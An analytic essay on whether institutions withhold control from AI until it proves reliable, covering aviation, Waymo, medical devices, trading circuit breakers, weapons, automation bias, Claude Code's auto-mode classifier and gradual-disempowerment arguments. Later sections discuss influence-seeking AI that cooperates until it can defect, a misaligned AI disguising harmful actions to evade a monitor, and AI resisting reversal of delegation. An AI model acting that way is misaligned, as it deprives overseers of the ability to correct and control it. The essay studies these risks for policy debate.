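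European regulators have also refused to remove a human pilot from the controls without proof that it is safe. Manufacturers wanted to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. A study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

This caution has failed at least once. Boeing gave software on its 737 MAX the power to push the nose down repeatedly based on a single sensor, and the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. The software was simple by AI standards, so the failure came from weak checking rather than complexity.

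### Waymo's path to driverless service

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, is the clearest example of a machine being given responsibility in stages. By October 2018, its cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads and nearly 7 billion in simulation. It started driverless tests in Phoenix in 2017, and in October 2018 California gave it the state's first permit to test without a safety operator, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, was allowed to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in 2023, and began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. It now operates in 15 American cities and begins in new places with closed-course trials and phased road tests, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent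 hazard" warning* (2026).

California requires every company to go through similar stages. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, describes rules from April 2026 under which a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a service. Each stage requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. A California State Assembly paper reports that 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have received one to test without a driver, and it describes Waymo as the only company with a permit for driverless service.

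The required mileage is weak evidence of safety by itself. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it crashes no more often than people do. California's rules work mainly because the state can monitor the cars after it grants a permit and withdraw the permit if necessary. In October 2023 it withdrew the permit of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet and the company failed to tell regulators the full story.

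By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, enough to make the company's own safety record meaningful. The table is based on the reductions Waymo reports compared with human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

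These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check them against the crash reports it must file with the government. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Of the four cities studied, only Austin had a higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

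The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo has driven almost 275 million miles, the distance needed to show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers if its cars had never been in a fatal crash. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. A single death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, even if the Waymo was not at fault.

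Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November 2026. Another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Similar incidents in May had led to a restriction, and Waymo had resumed freeway rides in late July after making corrections. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

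The ban is strong evidence for the caution premise, because the regulator acted even though nobody was hurt, the company had an excellent record, and its service was popular. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September. The case also shows the limits of a track record, since hundreds of millions of miles, mostly on city streets, did not show how the cars would handle roadworks on a freeway. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's changing software also makes it hard to draw firm conclusions.

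Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo with three less careful companies. Cruise closed, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture, and Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They infer that safety helps a company succeed, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had the wealth of Google's parent company behind it. Tesla's case also shows a gap in the rules, which let a company put its software in charge of most of the driving without passing the tests for driverless cars, as long as a person remains responsible. Tesla sold driver-assistance software to ordinary owners for years without a driverless permit, because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver.

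### Medicine

The FDA has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, mostly to read scans. The maker usually has to show only that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which seldom requires a new clinical trial.

Regulators have asked for more evidence when no doctor checks the result. In 2018 the FDA authorized the first AI system to make a diagnosis by itself, a camera-based test for eye disease caused by diabetes. The maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics, where it caught about 87 percent of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the other patients. The maker also accepted legal responsibility for the system's errors.

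Utah used a similar approach in a pilot program announced in January 2026. An AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, but doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone. The program leaves out riskier drugs such as strong painkillers, and the company behind the system has malpractice insurance for it. This is close to the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

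The chatbots that doctors consult have not gone through any such process. A 2016 law exempts some software from device rules if doctors can review the reasons for its recommendations themselves, and general-purpose chatbots are not sold as medical devices. Patients are protected only if doctors use their own judgment to check the chatbots' advice.

### Power grids and industrial control

Grids have long relied on automatic equipment for decisions that people are too slow to make, such as disconnecting a faulty line. Narayanan and Kapoor describe nuclear reactor control similarly, with engineers building narrow tools for the fast parts and people keeping control of the whole. In North America, the people who run the grid's main control rooms must hold a certificate. Grid companies use AI to forecast demand and wind farm output, but people still make the decisions that affect the whole system.

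In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries advised against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial control. Their guidance is not binding. The first generative AI tool at an American nuclear power plant, Diablo Canyon in California, searches documents and has no role in running the reactors.

Companies give machines control more readily where a mistake mainly costs money. In 2016, Google used an AI system from DeepMind to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centers. Two years later it let the system change the settings directly, within limits that ordinary software enforced, and operators could take back control at any time. No regulator had to approve this, although AI systems themselves depend on cooling to run.

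### The Flash Crash and the circuit breakers

In stock trading, machines gained control first, and most of the safeguards came later. On 6 May 2010, a large investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its software sold at 9 percent of the trading volume of the previous minute, without regard to price or time. According to the joint report by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, this rule created a feedback loop:

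1. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts.
2. They soon sold them again, largely to one another, which raised the trading volume.
3. The fund's software responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. Prices fell, and many other traders shut their systems down, so there were fewer buyers.

In one 14-second period, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9 percent below the previous day's close. The futures price began to recover after an automatic system at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Share prices took longer to recover, and exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices, some as low as a penny.

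Regulators responded within weeks with a rule that, from June 2010, stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with price bands that move with the market. Since 2013, all trading in American shares has paused for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent, while a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. Brokers must also check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange. That requirement was already in force in August 2012, when faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

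Narayanan and Kapoor cite the circuit breakers as proof that society can regulate a new danger once it appears. The episode supports that claim, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that people withhold control until a machine has proved reliable. Nobody required such proof before 2010, and the machines kept their control afterward, with high-frequency firms still accounting for roughly half of American share trading. Society tolerated the risk because it could cancel the worst trades and because prices recovered in minutes. Failures in a power grid or an army could not be reversed that way.

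### Weapons and nuclear command

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and the military must test them in realistic conditions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if the need is urgent, and some defensive weapons are exempt. The Phalanx gun, which has protected American warships since 1980, can shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order.

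Militaries give machines more control when an enemy puts them under pressure. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. In early 2026, Anthropic applied the caution premise when it refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that AI was not reliable enough. The Pentagon punished the company by designating it a supply chain risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan criticize as an abuse of government power.

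Governments have been firmer about nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its account of the meeting. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system.

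Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. The promise about nuclear weapons is therefore better documented than the broader one about war in general.

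### AI companies' own research

The AI Futures Project expects AI developers, governments and armies to matter more than hospitals or law firms, because the first three could make AI much more powerful. It argues that developers face no particular obstacle to using their newest models immediately, since they are skilled at using them and lightly regulated.

Microsoft's chief executive said in 2025 that AI wrote about 30 percent of the company's code, and by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Each company decides for itself what proof it needs before using its models internally. The EU's AI Act exempts much research and testing done before a product is released. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but it does not require a license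 for that use.

This is a reasonable way to treat ordinary programming, where tests catch many mistakes and engineers can undo the rest. It is less reassuring when the code is part of the next AI model or the system that monitors it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI methods do not quickly change the world, because companies must turn them into products and customers must adopt them. This delay protects the wider economy for a time, but it does not protect the AI company.

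### When people distrust algorithms

Psychologists have tested whether people are naturally reluctant to rely on machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to use business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Participants then chose whether to tie a bonus to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. In the first experiment, about two thirds of those who had not seen the model make forecasts chose it. Only about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts, including some wrong ones, did so, even though the model made smaller errors than people.

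Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, seem to contradict this. They asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, gave them some advice, and let them revise the guess. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

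On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from people. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds and was advised 170 would move to 159 if the advice came from an algorithm and to 156 if it came from people. National security experts gave little weight to advice from either source, which made their forecasts less accurate.

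The two results are consistent, because participants in the weight experiment never learned whether the algorithm had been wrong. People seem willing to trust a machine until they see it fail, and then they judge it more harshly than they would themselves. This helps explain why Waymo's mistakes at roadworks attract so much attention. It also means that people's natural reluctance to give machines control offers little protection when nobody sees a machine's mistakes.

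People are much more willing to use a machine when they have a little control over its output. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues found that about a third of participants chose an imperfect model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, while about three quarters chose it when they could adjust each forecast by a few points. An institution could likewise overcome its staff's reluctance by giving them an override that they seldom use.

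Reluctance to use AI also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 163 studies and found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and when the task does not call for attention to someone's personal circumstances. If either condition is missing, they tend to prefer a person. Aversion should therefore weaken as AI becomes visibly better at a job, except where people want to be treated as individuals.

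Surveys show a similar pattern. In a 2025 poll by the Pew Research Center, 74 percent of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66 percent in developing medicines, but 73 percent wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Doctors' views on patients using AI also depend on the task. In the American Medical Association's survey, 68 percent were happy for patients to ask AI about medications and side effects, while 49 percent would rarely or never want them to use it to interpret pathology results.

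People's stated wishes do not reliably predict what institutions will do. Most Americans have no say in how a bank trades or an army picks targets, and people use AI despite a general dislike of it. More than half of American workers used AI at work by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

### What goes with restraint

| Use of AI or automation | Can people see the harm and its cause? | Who is liable? | Must someone outside approve it first? | Restraint |
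|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes | Maker and airline | Yes | Strong |
| Driverless taxis | Yes | The company | Yes | Strong |
| Medical devices | Often | Maker, doctor or hospital | Yes | Moderate |
| Doctors' chatbots | Seldom | Mainly the doctor | No | Weak |
| Automated trading | Yes, if prices crash | The firm, for its own losses | Only in part | Weak before 2010, moderate since |
| Conventional weapons | Often hidden | Unclear | No, the military reviews itself | Weak in wartime |
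| AI companies' research | Seldom | Unclear | No | Depends on the company |

Restraint is strongest where people can see the harm, know whom to blame and have a regulator that can say no. Seven cases cannot show which of these matters most, and they tend to occur together because visible deaths often lead governments to set up regulators and assign blame. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison between transport and social media. The cause of a car crash is fairly easy to trace, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act.

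Liability affects who is careful. California's new rules let the police cite a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law (Zhou 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). But a doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice is likely to bear the blame personally, so the chatbot's maker has less reason to prove that it is safe. Doctors seem aware of this. When the American Medical Association asked them which regulatory steps would most increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules came first.

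Rivalry pushes institutions to give machines control, but less strongly when they would bear most of the harm from an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power plants, because a country that runs unsafe plants mainly harms itself. They expect civilian AI to resemble nuclear power. The comparison seems right for driverless cars but is less convincing for AI research, where a company that moves fast gains customers and talent, while much of the damage from a dangerous system could fall on outsiders.

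Nuclear launch is the exception to the pattern, since leaders have kept the decision for themselves even though no outside body licenses it and no court could settle the damages afterward. The possible harm is easy to imagine, and a president who handed over the decision would give up personal power. Most people who approve delegation don't give up such power. A manager who automates a department usually keeps their own job and may get a bonus.

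The regulators in the table also license particular uses, such as flying an airliner or carrying passengers, but a hospital, a bank, a ministry and a laboratory can all use the same general AI model. Each may adopt it as an office tool that needs no license, and staff can give it more important work later.

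## How control passes to machines in small steps

The caution premise assumes that at some point people will decide whether to trust a machine with a critical task. Its main critics think people may never make that decision. On their account, people delegate a little, find that it works, and delegate a little more. Each step is sensible given the one before, but nobody chooses the final result.

Imagine a bank that starts using AI to handle business loans.

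| Stage | What the AI does | What people do | Why the bank moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarizes applications | Decide | The summaries are accurate and save time |
| 2 | Recommends a decision | Decide, usually as recommended | Staff who overrule the AI are often wrong |
| 3 | Decides | Approve each decision | Approval takes a day and almost never changes anything |
| 4 | Decides and pays out | Check a sample | The sample contains few errors |
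| 5 | Sets the lending rules too | Read a monthly report | The AI's rules earn more money |

By stage 5 the AI has years of good results, so the bank has followed the rule about proving reliability first. But the results from each stage show only how well the AI did that stage's work, and applying lending rules well is limited evidence that it can write them well. The loan officers who could have judged the new rules have probably left. If most banks do the same, AI systems will decide which businesses in a country can borrow, even though no parliament or shareholders' meeting voted to give them that power.

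### Three versions of the argument

In *Takeover Not Required*, MIRI notes that developers now routinely connect their AI models to the internet and let them write and run code, because this makes the models more useful. Early safety researchers had debated how tightly developers would confine a powerful AI, and many assumed that nobody would simply connect one to the internet. Customers tend to switch to the best model they can afford. MIRI infers that, since people give the most work to the strongest system, one strong enough to threaten humanity would probably be running much of the economy already and would not have to seize anything.

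That argument explains how an AI could get power without a fight, but not why it would use that power to hurt people. The essay assumes that such a system would have goals incompatible with human survival. It also exaggerates how quickly people connect new models to everything, since airlines and power grids have not done so.

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes two connected scenarios. In one, AI gets very good at achieving goals that people can measure, which only roughly match the goals they care about. For example, if a police force measures crime by the number of reports, an AI could lower that number by discouraging victims from complaining. At first, people notice such problems and correct the measures, but as the systems become more complex, the corrections become too hard for people and they leave them to AI. There may never be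 a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because for a while people really are getting richer.

In Christiano's other story, training accidentally produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well because people give more work to systems that seem useful and harmless. Eventually society relies on so many automated systems that it could not recover if they failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they no longer benefit from it. Christiano thought it very plausible that such systems would appear by default, but said he did not know how common they would be.

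*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI misbehaving. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have much less reason to. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and most consumers can spend because they earn. If AI replaced their labor, they would lose influence along with their income.

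Kulveit and colleagues say that people have been safe because their own institutions needed them, and that AI could end that need. This challenges the skeptics' argument that people are safe because AI needs them.

| | What drives the change | Does it need misaligned AI? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeover Not Required* | AI is useful, and removing it gets more expensive | Not for the handover, but yes for the catastrophe | A hostile AI already runs critical systems |
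| *What failure looks like*, first story | AI pursues what people can measure | Yes, in a mild form | People can no longer steer society |
| *What failure looks like*, second story | Systems that seek influence do well in training | Yes | Many systems fail at once and people cannot regain control |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | AI outcompetes people at nearly all work | No | People lose influence, and perhaps the means to live |

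Better alignment would therefore help most with the first three. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its owner wants is not enough, because owners face pressure to replace people. Their version also requires the most capable AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. If AI stayed worse than people at a large part of the world's work, institutions would still need people and the argument would be much weaker. The forecasts of robot labor vary too widely for anyone to be confident either way.

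### Competition

MIRI illustrates the pressure to delegate with two investment firms that use equally good AI systems to guide their trading. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows its AI blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more.

The example assumes that the AI already trades better than people do. Before that point, the careful firm may well win, and a firm that delegates blindly can end up like Knight Capital, which faulty software nearly destroyed in 45 minutes. Careful oversight is therefore a competitive advantage as long as machines make frequent, expensive mistakes, and starts to become a disadvantage once those mistakes are rare.

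A simple model shows where the change comes. Let p be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of one check. Checking pays if

p × d × L > c

Suppose that an error costs the firm $1,000, a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, and a check costs $5.

| AI's error rate | Average loss prevented by a check | Does a $5 check pay? |
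|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40.00 | Yes |
| 1% | $8.00 | Yes |
| 0.625% | $5.00 | Break-even |
| 0.1% | $0.80 | No |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a firm that makes 1,000 decisions a day spends $5,000 on checks to prevent $800 of losses. A rival that stops checking saves a net $4,200 a day, which is the right choice if these are the only losses.

Now suppose that one decision in 10 million also causes a disaster that costs $1 billion, and that the firm would go bankrupt after paying $10 million of it. If reviewers would catch 80 percent of these decisions too, the prevention of disasters makes each check worth

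to society: 0.0000001 × 0.8 × $1 billion = $80

to the firm: 0.0000001 × 0.8 × $10 million = $0.80

If we include ordinary errors, a check is worth $1.60 to the firm and $80.80 to society as a whole. The firm stops checking because a check costs more than $1.60, even though it is worth 16 times its cost to society. Experience will not correct the firm's decision, because at 1,000 decisions a day it would wait 27 years on average for its first disaster.

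There is some evidence that human oversight already reduces output. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each command before it ran. In "auto mode", a separate AI program screens the commands instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes than those who don't. Anthropic sells the product, and the most enthusiastic programmers may have been the first to switch, so the true effect could be smaller. But a software company would find it hard to refuse even a 10 percent gain if its competitors had it.

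### Falling attention

In the model, the reviewer's skill is fixed, but in practice people watch less closely when a machine seldom fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine. As the machine improves, that person sees less happen, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

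People who rely on machines tend to accept their output without adequate checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that announced important events and some without. When the computer failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, while students without it noticed the same events 97 percent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it.

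Professionals, who have more at stake than students in a laboratory, make similar mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

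AI agents now provide much larger samples of how people check machines' actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 percent of requests, but most of the commands are presumably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. Hyrax, a software vendor, recounts a more informative test, in which Anthropic showed people 1,053 dangerous commands in the course of their work. They stopped 143, or 13.6 percent. The share they stopped fell from roughly 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

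These detection rates change the arithmetic of review a great deal. With the same $1,000 loss and $5 check:

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 1.3% |
| 13.6% | 3.7% |
| 5% | 10% |

The table shows how inattention and cost-cutting reinforce each other. As errors become rare, reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so the firm has reason to drop the review sooner than it would if reviewers stayed alert. The table does not describe Claude Code, because clicking "approve" there costs much less than $5.

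Users of Claude Code also delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports results that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 percent of steps compared with about 5 percent for new users.

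Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) calls the trend a steady accumulation of trust, but notes other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have learned the product well enough to change a setting they disliked. People who reached 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who gave up.

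The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that people just stop paying attention. So is another figure Hyrax cites, that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People seem to think about plans but approve commands without much thought. However, users may reject a plan only because their tastes differ, and we can't tell from an interruption rate whether they are stopping dangerous actions or merely annoying ones.

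Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, and its performance did not decline during a session. The company responded to the test by making auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, though enterprise customers still have to choose it. On these numbers, the change made users safer. It also moved the job of checking an AI from people to another AI, because people were bad at it. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, and if it misses the same dangers as the agent it watches, a person who has stopped reading the requests will not catch them.

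People soon get used to a new level of delegation. On the programmer Simon Willison's blog, an Anthropic employee marvels at "how much amnesia we have" about auto mode. He no longer remembers pressing the button to allow each step, though he did when he first used the product.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people the parts of a job that designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. She also warned that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience.

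A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* suggests that such losses can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the AI was introduced.

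| Examinations without AI | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer |
|---|---|---|
| In the three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| In the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |

Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A fall of 6 percentage points means that in roughly one patient in 17, they missed a growth they would previously have found. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small. The study was also observational, and doctors did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. A controlled trial in which doctors alternated between working with and without AI would give better evidence and would show whether practice restores the skill.

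A society can also lose a skill before AI can do the work, if people stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take, and people stop studying for those jobs. A student who believes that AI will soon read all medical scans has reason to avoid radiology now. If enough students avoid it, hospitals will have too few radiologists and will need the AI even if it turns out to be worse than expected.

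### Dependence of other systems

MIRI imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and begins to save 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that everyone recently accepted, but people would now see the removal as killing 100 patients a week.

They would be right. Over a year the hospital would lose 5,200 patients it could have saved, to avoid a danger that might not exist. Its director would need very good evidence to defend that decision. A real hospital would have other options, such as switching to a different AI or letting the AI advise while doctors decide. These would help if only one model were faulty, but much less if every good model had the same fault.

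Dependence also spreads beyond the original user. Suppose the hospital uses the AI to plan operations so efficiently that it closes two wards. The ambulance service then plans its routes around the remaining beds, and the city sells the land. Removing the AI would now mean rebuilding wards as well as hiring planners, and many people who never chose the AI now rely on its plan. Decisions like these make the AI harder to shut down, even though none of them is about shutdown. MIRI compares this dependence with the way architects assume that every building will have electricity.

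### Decisions too fast or complex to check

Some decisions happen too fast for a person to review. In the Flash Crash, software traded thousands of contracts within seconds. Other decisions are slow enough to review but too complicated to understand. MIRI argues that making such decisions is the purpose of superintelligent AI, since people would want it for problems they cannot solve themselves. A beginner at chess cannot tell why a grandmaster moved a piece, and doctors asked to approve an AI's plan to cure all cancers might be just as baffled.

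The chess comparison leaves out that people can check some answers they could not have found themselves. They can verify a mathematical proof, or have a computer verify it, and they can test a new drug on patients without understanding how an AI designed it. Checking is hardest for decisions about how to govern, such as a pension reform or a military strategy, where nobody can run a trial and the results take decades to arrive.

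Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that many such gaps will open. They think superhuman speed matters in few real tasks, and they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, because chance limits how accurate any forecast can be. The AI Futures Project replies that human forecasters have improved greatly since the 1980s, so there is no reason to assume that today's best have reached the limit. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasting, AI systems can make more decisions than people can review. A hundred reviewers who each check 200 decisions a day can cover all of a firm's decisions if it makes 20,000 a day, but only 2 percent if it makes a million.

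The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this gradual loss of control more than killer robots. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that within 5 to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Few people understand finance now, and the rest rely on experts who do. Harari's fear would come true if those experts had to rely on AI in the same way.

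### Can people take control back?

The simplest reply is that delegation is reversible. If a machine performs badly, its owner can give the job back to a person, and institutions have made similar reversals. The US Naval Academy had dropped lessons in navigating by the stars, then brought them back in 2015 because the Navy worried that an enemy could disable satellite navigation. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within days of an incident.

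In both cases someone noticed the problem, had the authority to act, and could still find people able to do the work. California had millions of human drivers, and the Navy had instructors who knew celestial navigation. The mechanisms above erode these conditions. Delegation stays reversible only if institutions pay to keep skills, staff and older equipment that they hardly use, and competition tends to cut such spending.

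The scale of delegation also affects whether people can reverse it. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse this, because the AI systems doing almost all the work would not want them to and could stop them. The AI systems would only object if they had a stake in the outcome. If they didn't, people could still order the reversal, but rebuilding would be very expensive.

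### Overseeing AI as the main human job

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with much of the case against human review. They say that if a person has to approve every action, the approval either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. Anthropic's data bear them out. But they regard this as an extreme form of oversight, and expect people to use others:

- **Auditing**, which examines a system before use and at intervals afterward.
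- **Monitoring**, which alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behavior.
- **Fail-safes**, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions.
- **Least privilege**, which gives a system access only to what its task requires.

They think people's work will become mostly specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, much as factory work changed from making things by hand to supervising machines.

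Review can be worth paying for if it targets the riskiest decisions. Suppose a monitor flags 1 percent of decisions, and these contain 90 percent of both the ordinary errors and the disasters. A flagged decision is then 90 times as likely as the average decision to be an error or a disaster. In the earlier example, checking a flagged decision is worth 90 × $1.60, or $144, to the firm, so even a selfish firm would pay $5 for the check. Reviewers would also see more real errors, which should keep them alert.

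All of this requires a monitor that can tell which decisions are dangerous. This is feasible when the danger has familiar signs, such as a command that deletes files or a payment to a new account. It is much harder when the danger is new, or when a misaligned AI knows what the monitor looks for and makes harmful actions look routine. The AI Futures Project accepts this kind of control for AI near the human level but expects it to fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still has to worry about whether its own staff are working for the enemy.

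Narayanan and Kapoor also rely mainly on market forces to keep AI under control. The review model supports this view when the error rate is 5 percent. At 0.1 percent, the market rewards less oversight, and the only reason for more is the risk of disasters that firms do not pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation should reinforce the market, but their reply depends on regulation more than they suggest.

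### Regulation after accidents

Narayanan and Kapoor list industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation. Firms could leave the cost of accidents to workers and customers. Governments then used inspections, standards and liability to make firms bear that cost, and this kind of competition ended. In the example above, a rule that made the firm liable for the whole $1 billion would raise the value of a check from $1.60 to $80.80, if the firm had insurance or enough money to pay.

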